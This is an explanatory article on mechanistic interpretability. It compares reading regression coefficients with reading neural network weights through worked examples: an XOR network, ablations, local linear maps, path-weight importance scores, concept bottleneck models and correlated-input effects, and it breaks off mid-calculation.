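# Whether the parameters of large neural networks can be read as human concepts, and how they compare with regression coefficients

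## What a parameter is in a regression and in a neural network

A parameter is a number in a model that is set during training and stays fixed while the model is in use. A linear regression has a handful of parameters, and people routinely read them as plain statements, such as how much a price rises per square metre. Neural networks, the models behind current chatbots and translation systems, also consist of parameters used in the same simple multiplication and addition, but the largest networks have around a trillion of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) judge in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the field has found a good deal of structure in the intermediate quantities that networks compute, but has made little progress on how the parameters do the computing.

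### A regression with two inputs

Here is a linear regression, with invented numbers, that predicts the price of a flat in euros from its area in square metres and the age of its building in years:

price = 50,000 + 3,000 × area − 1,000 × age

For an 80-square-metre flat in a 20-year-old building, the model predicts 50,000 + 240,000 − 20,000 = 270,000 euros. The formula has three parameters. The 3,000 is the regression coefficient of area, which means the model predicts 3,000 euros more for each extra square metre if the building's age stays the same. The −1,000 is the coefficient of age, which means the model predicts 1,000 euros less for each extra year of the building's age if the flat's area stays the same. The 50,000 is the intercept, the starting point to which the model adds the other two terms.

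These sentences are easy to write for two reasons. First, the 3,000 is the same for the step from 30 to 31 square metres as for the step from 150 to 151, and the same in new and old buildings. Second, someone chose and named the inputs before fitting the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the parameters of a linear model as strengths of association between each feature and the label, where "feature" means an input column and "label" means the quantity to predict. Researchers who study neural networks instead use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network itself represents, and the word has that sense from here on.

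### A network small enough to check by hand

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, or unit. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) defines a unit as something that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Up to that last step, a neuron is a linear regression. The simplest nonlinear function in common use is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

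The following network has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

output = h2 − 2·h1

It computes whether exactly one of the two inputs is on, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Jurafsky and Martin print nearly the same network with the two neurons in the opposite order, which doesn't change the result. All four possible inputs fit in a table.

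| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The input x1 enters both neurons with the same weight, 1. In the price formula, a positive coefficient on area means that more area gives a higher price. Here, switching x1 on raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x2 is on. No single number is therefore "the effect of x1", even though every weight in the network is known.

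The course exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* shows that a linear regression on the same four cases gives both inputs a coefficient of 0 and sets the intercept to 0.5, so it predicts 0.5 whatever the input. Each zero is a correct average of an effect of +1 and an effect of −1, but it describes neither effect. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert with proving in 1969 that a single neuron with a yes-or-no output cannot compute XOR either, whatever its weights.

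### Layers, activations and directions

The neurons h1 and h2 form a layer. In a larger network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, so the network is a chain of functions. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes this chain as one function nested inside another. The weights of a layer form a weight matrix, a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. In the small network, the first weight matrix is two by two, and every entry is 1. With the two biases (−1 and 0), the two output weights (−2 and 1) and the output bias (0), the network has nine parameters.

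The values of h1 and h2 are activations, which are numbers the network computes from a particular input. They change from row to row of the table, while the weights stay the same.

Both neurons happen to represent something that one can name. The activation of h1 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, and the activation of h2 is the number of inputs that are on. The mixture h2 − 2·h1 represents a property that neither neuron represents alone, namely that exactly one input is on. If one plots the two activations as a point in a plane, this mixture measures (up to a scale factor) how far the point lies along an arrow that runs two steps back on the h1 axis for each step forward on the h2 axis. Such a fixed mixture of neurons is a direction, and researchers usually look for features among the directions of a layer, which include single neurons as a special case. A layer can hold more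 features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, which is called superposition.

The final step of the small network, output = h2 − 2·h1, is a linear regression with h1 and h2 as its inputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observed in *Learning Internal Representations* that a hidden unit in their own XOR network is just another input to the output unit. Jurafsky and Martin extend this observation to networks that sort inputs into categories. They describe a network with one hidden layer as building a new representation of the input and then running a multinomial logistic regression on it, which gives a probability for each category. The network develops the features in that regression during training, whereas a statistician would have picked them by hand.

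So the −2 can be read in the familiar way, to mean that raising h1 by one unit while h2 stays the same lowers the output by 2. This is true of the formula, but in the table h1 never changes without h2 changing too, so no pair of inputs can produce that comparison.

### From nine parameters to a trillion

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then adds to those numbers. One part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles every token separately and works much like the small network above. The other part, attention, moves information from one token's list to another's. How much it moves depends on the activations, so some attention weights affect the output by controlling where other signals go. A final matrix converts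 the list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This last step is again a regression on learned features, with a separate set of coefficients for each possible next token.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer of this type. It has four layers, 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, and it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. In each layer, the matrix leading into the neurons contains 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million. The whole model has about 67 million parameters.

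That is tiny by current standards. According to *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral AI's model page of October 2026, the French company's flagship has about 1.05 trillion parameters, more than 15,000 times as many. About 49 billion of them are active for any given token, because the model is a mixture of experts, which routes each token through only part of the network. Later that month, the company released the weights of an improved version, as it announced in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Anyone with enough disk space can now look up any of its parameters, but it is difficult to put into words what they mean.

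### Removing a weight and measuring the effect

Researchers usually find out what part of a network does by ablation, which means setting the part to zero, or otherwise removing it, and seeing what changes. The table below gives the output of the small network intact, after two ablations, and after an edit that doubles a weight.

| x1 | x2 | Intact | Weight x1→h1 set to 0 | Weight x1→h2 set to 0 | Weight x1→h1 raised to 2 |
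|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The two ablated weights have the same value and come from the same input, x1. Removing the weight into h1 makes the output wrong only when both inputs are on, while removing the weight into h2 makes it wrong whenever x1 is on. Ablation can also be partial. Halving the weight into h1 gives an output of 1 when both inputs are on, midway between 0 for the intact network and 2 after full removal.

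Ablations can mislead when parts cancel each other out. With both inputs on, h2 contributes +2 to the output and h1 contributes −2. Removing h1 alone raises the output to 2, and removing h2 alone lowers it to −2, but removing both leaves it at 0, as if neither had mattered. To avoid this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues call a set of parts unimportant on a given input only if removing any combination of them, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. By that standard, both neurons are important here.

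A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and researchers can measure how far an ablation shifts them with cross-entropy or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. KL divergence compares the ablated model's probabilities with the intact model's, regardless of which token actually came next. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the intact model's probability divided by the ablated model's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two lists of probabilities are identical.

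Cross-entropy and KL divergence can give different results for the same ablation. Suppose an intact model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "floor" 0.2 and "sofa" 0.1, and an ablation swaps the probabilities of "floor" and "sofa". If the next word is "mat", cross-entropy is 0.36 before and after the ablation, but the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions is about 0.07.

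Bushnaq and colleagues report a cross-entropy of 2.71 for their intact model and between 2.72 and 3.02 for versions they rebuilt from simpler pieces, depending on how they switched pieces off. With natural logarithms, 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 per cent for the correct token, and 3.02 corresponds to 4.9 per cent. These are averages over a great deal of text, so a small rise can hide a large error on a rare kind of sentence.

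### Four meanings of interpreting a parameter

Someone who claims to have interpreted a parameter may mean that they can say what it connects, when it matters, what it computes, or what happens if it changes. In the price formula these hardly differ, because knowing the coefficient is enough to answer all four questions. The coefficient 3,000 connects area to price, matters for every flat, and multiplies the area by 3,000, and raising it to 3,100 adds 100 euros per square metre to each prediction. For the weight from x1 to h1 in the small network, each question needs a separate answer.

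The parameter connects x1 to h1. Anyone can see this from the network's architecture, but it is informative only if both x1 and h1 have a meaning.

The ablation shows that the weight matters only when both inputs are on. When only x1 is on, the weight still carries a signal of 1 into the neuron, but the bias of −1 cancels it. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish between carrying a signal and affecting the output in their own model. They use "subcomponent activation" for how strongly a piece of the weights responds to the activations that reach it, and "causal importance" for whether the model needs that piece to produce its output on a given input.

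*What it computes* on its own is only x1 times one. Together with the weight from x2 and the bias, it computes "both inputs are on". That concept belongs to the three parameters as a group, and no part of it belongs to this weight in particular.

*What follows if it is changed* depends on the change. Setting the weight to 0 makes the network count active inputs. Raising it to 2 makes the output wrong when only x1 is on, even though ablating the weight had no effect in that case. Knowing for which inputs a weight can be deleted safely is therefore not enough to predict what another edit will do.

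Research on larger models often answers several of these questions at once. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a piece of a weight matrix as a mechanism with three attributes: the direction it reads from the incoming activations, the direction it writes to the outgoing ones, and the contexts in which it fires. The two directions show what the piece connects, the contexts show when it matters, and all three together partly explain what it computes. The effect of an edit on the final output still depends on every later layer.

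### What counts as a human concept

A human concept here means a property that a person can put into words and then recognise in new cases without consulting the network. "Area in square metres" and "both inputs are on" are examples. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree node that represents all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. He calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation like this, and notes that the inputs themselves must therefore be interpretable.

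Inside a network, meeting that condition takes work, because nobody names h1 in advance. A reader can name it with confidence because the table lists all four possible inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so any name for one of its parts is based on a sample of text and may not fit other text.

The concept may be one that mainly specialists use. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one piece of an attention layer as active on a subset of copula verbs, which are verbs such as "is" and "seems" that link a subject to a description. "Copula verb" is a human concept, but the piece responds to only some copula verbs, so someone who knew only the label could not say whether it would respond to the next one in the text.

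## The case that regression coefficients have meanings and network weights do not

A buyer who knows the 3,000 in the price formula can work out what the model will predict for a larger flat in the same building without looking at anything else. Knowing that the weight from x1 to h1 is 1 gives no comparable help. Both numbers multiply an input, so the difference must come from the rest of each model. The argument for the contrast is that a simple regression meets five conditions that make its coefficients readable, and that the hidden layer of a network meets none of them.

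### Five conditions for reading a coefficient

One condition for a coefficient to have a meaning is that the inputs have names, as area and age do. In a network, the weight from x1 to h1 connects a named input to a neuron that nobody named in advance. Deeper in the network, a weight connects two such neurons.

The effects must also be additive, meaning that the contribution of one input does not depend on the others. The two-neuron network breaks this condition because the effect of x1 depends on x2, and replacing the coefficients with curves would not help. If the output were f1(x1) + f2(x2), for any functions f1 and f2, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both totals equal f1(0) + f1(1) + f2(0) + f2(1). In the XOR table, the totals are 0 and 2.

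A coefficient also needs fixed units. The 3,000 is in euros per square metre, which converts to about 279 euros per square foot. The activation of h1 has no unit. Multiplying both weights into h1 and its bias by 10, and dividing its output weight by 10, makes the neuron's activation ten times as large but leaves the network's output the same for every input. The weight from x1 to h1 is now 10 instead of 1, so its size has no meaning on its own.

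For parameters to have meanings, there should also be a unique best fit. Least squares, the usual regression method, gives a single set of coefficients as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. For neural networks, Kingston, Maier and Lambert note in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that no training algorithm is certain to find the best solution and that many combinations of weights can perform about equally well. Some combinations are exactly equivalent, since swapping h1 and h2 along with their weights doesn't change the network's output.

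Finally, the terms must be few enough to hold in mind. The price formula has three, while a single matrix in the model of Bushnaq and colleagues has 2.4 million. A regression with thousands of inputs also fails this condition, so the condition depends on a model's size rather than on whether it is a regression or a network.

The failure of additivity is the most serious problem, because people use hidden layers largely to model effects that depend on one another. The lack of names and of a common scale is easier to address, since people can look for a neuron's name by studying what activates it and can agree on a scale for activations.

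### Räz on why simple models are interpretable

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) asks why people find certain models interpretable. On his account, people understand the function from a model's inputs to its outputs. How well they understand it is a matter of degree and depends on how far they can grasp the function, for example by seeing how the output responds to a changed input or by picturing the function's shape.

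A linear model is easy to grasp for several reasons. Its graph is a flat plane, each parameter is the strength of one input's effect, and the effects add up. A given change in an input also produces the same change in the output everywhere. Räz emphasizes this last property because it lets someone who knows how the model behaves at one point infer how it behaves at every other point.

Decision trees lack that property but are still interpretable. A tree might split flats by whether they are larger than 60 square metres, then by whether the building is older than 30 years, and assign one fixed price to each of the resulting groups. You can't infer one group's price from another's, but you can understand the tree by reading its short list of splits from the top down. This works only while the tree is small, since a tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite set of data.

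Some models fall between linear models and networks, giving up some simplicity but keeping some readability. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, so price might rise steeply with area up to 50 square metres and slowly after that. Because the model still adds the curves together, a reader can study them one at a time. A method called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) also allows products of inputs. It builds its terms from functions with the same bent shape as a ReLU and sorts them by the inputs they involve, first single inputs, then pairs, and so on. XOR is easy to read in this form, as x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Each input adds 1 when it equals 1, and the product subtracts 2 when both do. A function that isn't additive can therefore still be readable if it has only a few simple interactions.

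Räz concludes that models become harder to interpret as they use more inputs, grow larger, respond less linearly to single inputs, and contain more complex interactions between inputs. Deep networks are hard to interpret in all four respects. He does not combine the four into one score, because a small decision tree can contain interactions among many inputs and still be easy to follow.

His account concerns the function a model computes, so it is easier for networks to satisfy than the five conditions. Rescaling h1 or swapping it with h2 doesn't change the function, so neither counts against the network on his view. The distinction between understanding the function and reading the parameters hardly matters in a linear model, where each parameter translates directly into behaviour. But someone could understand part of a network's function without being able to read any of its weights.

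### Local coefficients inside a ReLU network

A ReLU network does contain something very close to regression coefficients. Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-neuron network can take any value, including fractions. As long as neither neuron switches between off (an activation of zero) and on, the network's output is a linear formula in x1 and x2.

| Where the input lies | h1 | h2 | Output | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
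|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 below 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 between 0 and 1 | off | on | x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 above 1 | on | on | 2 − x1 − x2 | −1 | −1 |

For the input (0.3, 0.4), the output is 0.7, and a small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount. For (0.8, 0.9), the output is 0.3, and a small increase in x1 lowers the output by the same amount. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) works through a nearly identical network for inputs of −1 and 1 and arrives at the same three pairs of coefficients. The fourth combination, with h1 on and h2 off, never occurs, because x1 + x2 would have to be both above 1 and below 0.

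The same holds for ReLU networks of any depth. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that such a network is equivalent to a finite set of linear models, each of which applies in its own convex region of the input space. The coefficients for a given input are the product of the weight matrices, with the rows for inactive neurons set to zero. Every local coefficient therefore combines weights from all the layers.

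Within its region, a local coefficient meets most of the five conditions. It belongs to a named input, its effect adds to those of the other coefficients, and its units are those of the output divided by those of the input. It also stays the same when someone rescales or reorders the hidden neurons. But it does not support Räz's inference from the local to the global. A ReLU network resembles a decision tree with a small regression at the end of each branch, but it lacks the short list of questions a reader could use to find which branch applies.

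The regions are also too numerous to list. Sattelberg and colleagues report that the largest possible number grows exponentially with a network's depth, and that trained networks typically have more regions than training examples. They could group regions together and keep much of a network's accuracy, which suggests that many of the local formulas are redundant. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) instead builds local formulas from subsets of the active neurons. In one of its examples, one path through a network describes the evidence for a category and another describes the evidence against it, which a single set of coefficients would merge.

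### Local linear maps of language models

Recent language models mostly use smooth curves in place of the ReLU, and they also rescale their activations and compute attention, so they have no regions in which the coefficients are exactly constant. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) nevertheless freezes a model's nonlinear parts at the values they take on one particular text, which gives a linear formula that reproduces the model's output for that text.

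Swish, for example, is one of the smooth curves. It multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.88 turns Swish into multiplication by 0.88, which is linear and gives the same 1.76. Golden treats the normalisation steps and the attention pattern the same way. He then computes the Jacobian of the frozen model, a matrix of the rates of change of every output number with respect to every input number. Multiplying this matrix by the input reproduced the final activations of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

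Unlike regression coefficients, these numbers do not show how much the output changes when an input changes. At x = 2, the coefficient of 0.88 correctly accounts for Swish's output of 1.76. But raising x to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, while the frozen coefficient predicts a rise of 0.088. Golden himself says that the match holds only at the exact input and that the matrix would be extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models, since their inputs are separate tokens with nothing in between. Still, finding the effect of replacing one word with another requires computing a second matrix.

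There are also many coefficients to interpret. In Llama 3.2 3B, each input token has its own 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, or about 9.4 million coefficients. Golden finds that a few directions account for most of each matrix and translates those directions into their nearest tokens. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these tokens include "bridge", "Marin" and the predicted word "most", and others with no clear connection to the text. The translations are unintelligible in the early layers.

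*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) examines how much the local maps have in common by comparing Jacobians of the layers of Gemma-2-2B on randomly sampled inputs. At each layer, a few directions dominate, and their relative strengths are very similar from one input to the next. The directions themselves could still differ between inputs, so the paper also considers how well they line up.

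Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians instead. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines their "Jacobian lens" as the mean Jacobian between two layers over a body of text. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the earlier layer. In the middle layers of a standard transformer, these directions were interpretable, and adding or removing them strongly affected the model. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the usual justification for a Jacobian applies only close to one input, while the lens averages over many prompts and positions. In the XOR network, averaging over equal numbers of inputs from the regions with coefficients 1 and −1 gives 0, the same uninformative result as the linear regression. The strong effects of adding or removing directions suggest that such cancellation is far from complete in those middle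 layers.

### Multiplying weights along paths

Long before language models, researchers in fields such as ecology and hydrology wanted one importance score for each input of a trained network. In 1991, G. D. Garson proposed a method that uses only the weights. For every path from an input through a hidden neuron to the output, it multiplies the two weights and drops the sign. It then calculates each input's share of the total at each neuron, adds up each input's shares across the neurons, and converts the sums to percentages. In the two-neuron network, x1 and x2 each receive half of h1 and half of h2, so each has an importance of 50 per cent.

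Kingston and colleagues explain that because Garson's method drops the signs, it can rate an input as very important even when the input raises the output through one neuron and lowers it almost as much through another. Olden and Jackson (2002) kept the signs and added up the products. For x1, this gives 1 × 1 through h2 plus 1 × (−2) through h1, a total of −1.

This total is exactly right when the neurons are linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) shows that a network with one linear hidden layer reduces to a regression whose coefficients are these sums. The paper then applies the same formula to networks with curved activation functions, as a measure of relative contribution. In the ReLU network, the total of −1 is the local coefficient for inputs that turn both neurons on, but it has the wrong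 sign where only h2 is on. Neither method uses the biases, although h1's bias of −1 determines where h1 turns on.

The signed sums can still be useful for ranking inputs. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated artificial data in which they knew how much each input mattered. The rankings from the signed sums had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings. Other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's scored lowest even though ecologists used it most. Mendez and colleagues also found that, in data on human metabolism, the signed sums and an established linear method picked out similar substances. But a ranking is less informative than a coefficient because it does not show what will happen when an input changes in a particular case.

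An experiment by Kingston and colleagues shows how wrong the numbers can be. They generated a time series in which each value was 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise. They trained one network on only those three earlier values, with no hidden neurons, and another on the previous 15 values, with two hidden neurons.

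| | True value | 3 inputs, no hidden neurons | 15 inputs, 2 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The larger network predicted the noisy data slightly better, but its two highest scores were for inputs that had no effect. Kingston and colleagues conclude that it had learned the wrong relationship. The scores may also be inaccurate. If the output really rose by 3.5 for each unit increase in two irrelevant inputs, the network's predictions should have been far off, but on a graph they nearly matched those of the smaller network.

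Olden and Jackson proposed removing irrelevant inputs by shuffling the target values, retraining the network many times, and keeping an input only if its score is higher than 95 per cent of the scores from the shuffled data. When Kingston and colleagues applied this test repeatedly, it found the correct three inputs. But it also removed every hidden neuron, so the scores became accurate only once the network had nearly become a regression.

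Garson's method is still used despite these criticisms. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* uses it to rank influences on happiness and cites as an advantage that it requires no additional training.

### Rudin's conclusion and additive networks

If explanations extracted from a network are this unreliable, one response is to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should do this for high-stakes decisions. As Räz reports her argument, interpretable models are in many cases no less accurate. He agrees that understanding a whole model is better than explaining single predictions when other things, including accuracy, are equal.

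Neural additive models are an attempt to follow this advice while using neural networks. They give each input its own small network and add up the outputs. For the flats, one network would turn area into an amount in euros, a second would do the same for age, and the prediction would be the sum. The weights inside the small networks are as hard to read as any others, but there is no need to read them, because a plot of each network's output against its single input shows everything that network does.

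An additive model loses accuracy to the extent that its inputs interact. If area and age contribute separately, it loses none. For XOR, even the best additive model can only predict 0.5 every time, like the linear regression. Adding small networks for chosen pairs of inputs solves XOR but leaves more plots to read. Text is much harder, since the contribution of a word such as "not" depends almost entirely on the words around it.

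### Coefficients on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes only its last step readable. An ordinary network does the difficult part, predicting a set of concepts that people have named and labelled, and the model then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A model for identifying birds might score a photograph for "red wings" and "hooked beak", then use a linear formula to turn the scores into a choice of species. The coefficients in that formula apply to named inputs, and their effects add up as they do in a regression.

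However, the names can be misleading because of a problem called leakage. Suppose the model gives red-winged birds a score of 0.97 when the photograph shows water and 0.91 when it shows land. Both scores correctly indicate red wings. But if one species lives mainly on water, the small difference helps to identify it, and training for accuracy on species will reinforce the difference. The coefficient on "red wings" then partly measures the presence of water. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this information about water, but it would also remove real uncertainty about the wings, which can make the model less accurate.

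The company Guide Labs released a similar language model in February 2026 and described it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first inherently interpretable language model. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the model treats each concept as either present or absent and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. It multiplies each embedding by its concept's activation, adds up the results, and passes only this sum to the final matrix that scores the possible next tokens.

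Written out, the score of a token (its logit) is

logit = k1·c1 + k2·c2 + … + u1·d1 + u2·d2 + …

where the k's are the activations of concepts with labels and the u's are the activations of concepts without labels. Each c or d comes from multiplying a concept's embedding by the token's row in the final matrix. Both are fixed after training, so the c's and d's are true regression coefficients, the same for every text. If "cooking" had a coefficient of 2 for the token "oven", switching that concept fully on would raise the logit of "oven" by 2 whatever the other concepts were doing. After the softmax, this would make "oven" about 7.4 times as likely relative to any token whose logit had not changed.

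The formula is very long because every concept has a separate coefficient for every token in the vocabulary. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an automated system the company built to produce labels, which annotated more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. The unlabelled concepts typically far outnumber the labelled ones. The same page also describes a leftover part of the sum that belongs to no concept. People can name some of the unlabelled concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company had not trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. These names depend on samples of text, as do the names people give to neurons in ordinary networks.

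A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this conflicts with the company's equations, in which every concept with a non-zero coefficient and activation contributes to the logit. Two weaker versions of the objection remain, because an activation may carry information besides the concept in its label, as in the bird example, and the unlabelled concepts may contribute most to the predictions. Removing all the labelled concepts and measuring the rise in cross-entropy would show how much the predictions depend on them.

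Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B, which it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the concept layer affects accuracy. That would require comparing Steerling-8B with a model that has the same architecture and training data but no concept layer.

Even a perfect result there would not explain most of the network's weights. The billions that compute the concept activations are in ordinary hidden layers, where a single weight is no easier to interpret than the one from x1 to h1.

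## The case that regression coefficients are hard to read too

The price formula is an easy case, with two inputs and no noise. Regressions on real data often have many inputs that rise and fall together, and people regularly misread the results. Critics of the contrast between coefficients and network weights mostly accept that weights are hard to read, but they argue that people are too confident when they read coefficients.

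### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks depends on which part of the model someone wants to understand. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation for each part of the model. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on new datasets, while deep learning offers no such guarantee.

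Lipton gives linear models a clear advantage only in algorithmic transparency. Nobody can work through a regression with thousands of inputs by hand, but anyone can work through the nine-parameter XOR network. Linear models can also lose decomposability, because they often match the accuracy of networks only after someone has converted the raw data into elaborate inputs. A coefficient on "logarithm of area, divided by the district median and capped at the 95th percentile" is much harder to put into words than a coefficient on "area". Networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs at least have plain meanings.

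This argument weakens the claim that linear models are readable more than it supports the claim that networks are. Decomposability requires understandable parameters and calculations as well as understandable inputs, so plain inputs meet only part of the condition. The capped logarithm has a written definition, however awkward, which a hidden neuron lacks.

Lipton (2017) argues in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but does not explain what in the world its predictions depend on. Like a neural network, it cannot separate essential correlations from spurious ones. He thinks people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all models trained on labelled examples share.

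### How a correlated input changes a coefficient

The coefficient of an input depends on which other inputs are in the regression. Here are four flats, with invented prices:

| Area (m²) | Rooms | Price (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 225,000 |
| 50 | 3 | 175,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 375,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 325,000 |

Least squares gives different coefficients for the same four flats, depending on the inputs:

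| Inputs in the regression | Coefficient of area | Coefficient of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Area only | 3,000 | |
| Rooms only | | 25,000 |
| Area and rooms | 4,000 | −25,000 |

An extra room adds 25,000 euros to the predicted price of a flat if the regression leaves out area, and subtracts 25,000 if it includes area. Neither regression contains a mistake. With area included, the coefficient compares flats of the same size, so an extra room means that the same space is divided into smaller rooms. With area left out, the coefficient also reflects the 12.5 square metres that come with an extra room on average. These are worth 12.5 × 4,000 = 50,000 euros, which raises the coefficient from −25,000 to 25,000. Similarly, each extra square metre comes with 0.04 extra rooms on average, so leaving out rooms lowers the coefficient of area from 4,000 to 4,000 − 0.04 × 25,000 = 3,000.

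The phrase "with the other inputs held fixed" therefore means something different in each regression, and a reader who sees only the coefficient cannot know which comparison it describes. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The people most at risk may be the most likely to get vaccinated, which would make the vaccine look harmful in a model that leaves those inputs out.

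### A channel with no information and twice the weight

An input can even get a large coefficient when it has no relationship to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem for brain recordings. Researchers often train a linear classifier on these recordings to distinguish two mental states, then treat the channels with large weights as the places where brain activity differs.

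In the simplest example, channel 1 records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights have the same magnitude, even though only channel 1 contains the signal.

Their main example has two classes, which could be imagined movements of the left and right hand. The average reading of the two channels is (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only channel 1 differs between them. Within each class, the readings scatter around the average with this covariance matrix:

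| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Channel 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

Each diagonal entry is the variance of the noise in one channel. The −0.30 means that when noise pushes one channel up, it tends to push the other down.

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, gives the best possible classifier for data of this kind. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the class averages:

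difference = (1.5, 0) − (−1.5, 0) = (3, 0)

determinant = 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.063

weight of channel 1 = 0.15 × 3 / 0.063 ≈ 7.1

weight of channel 2 = 0.30 × 3 / 0.063 ≈ 14.3

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they can be written as (1, 2). Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, although it has no information about the class.

The weight of 2 on channel 2 comes entirely from the noise. Dividing the covariance by the variance of channel 2 gives −0.30 / 0.15 = −2, so for each unit of noise in channel 2, channel 1 is on average 2 units too low. Adding twice the reading of channel 2 compensates for this. The noise variance falls from 1.02 in channel 1 to 1.02 − 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42 in the weighted sum, while the class averages stay 3 apart. Haufe and colleagues report a correlation with the class of 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 (zero apart from sampling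 error), and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix undoes the effect of the noise:

channel 1: 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

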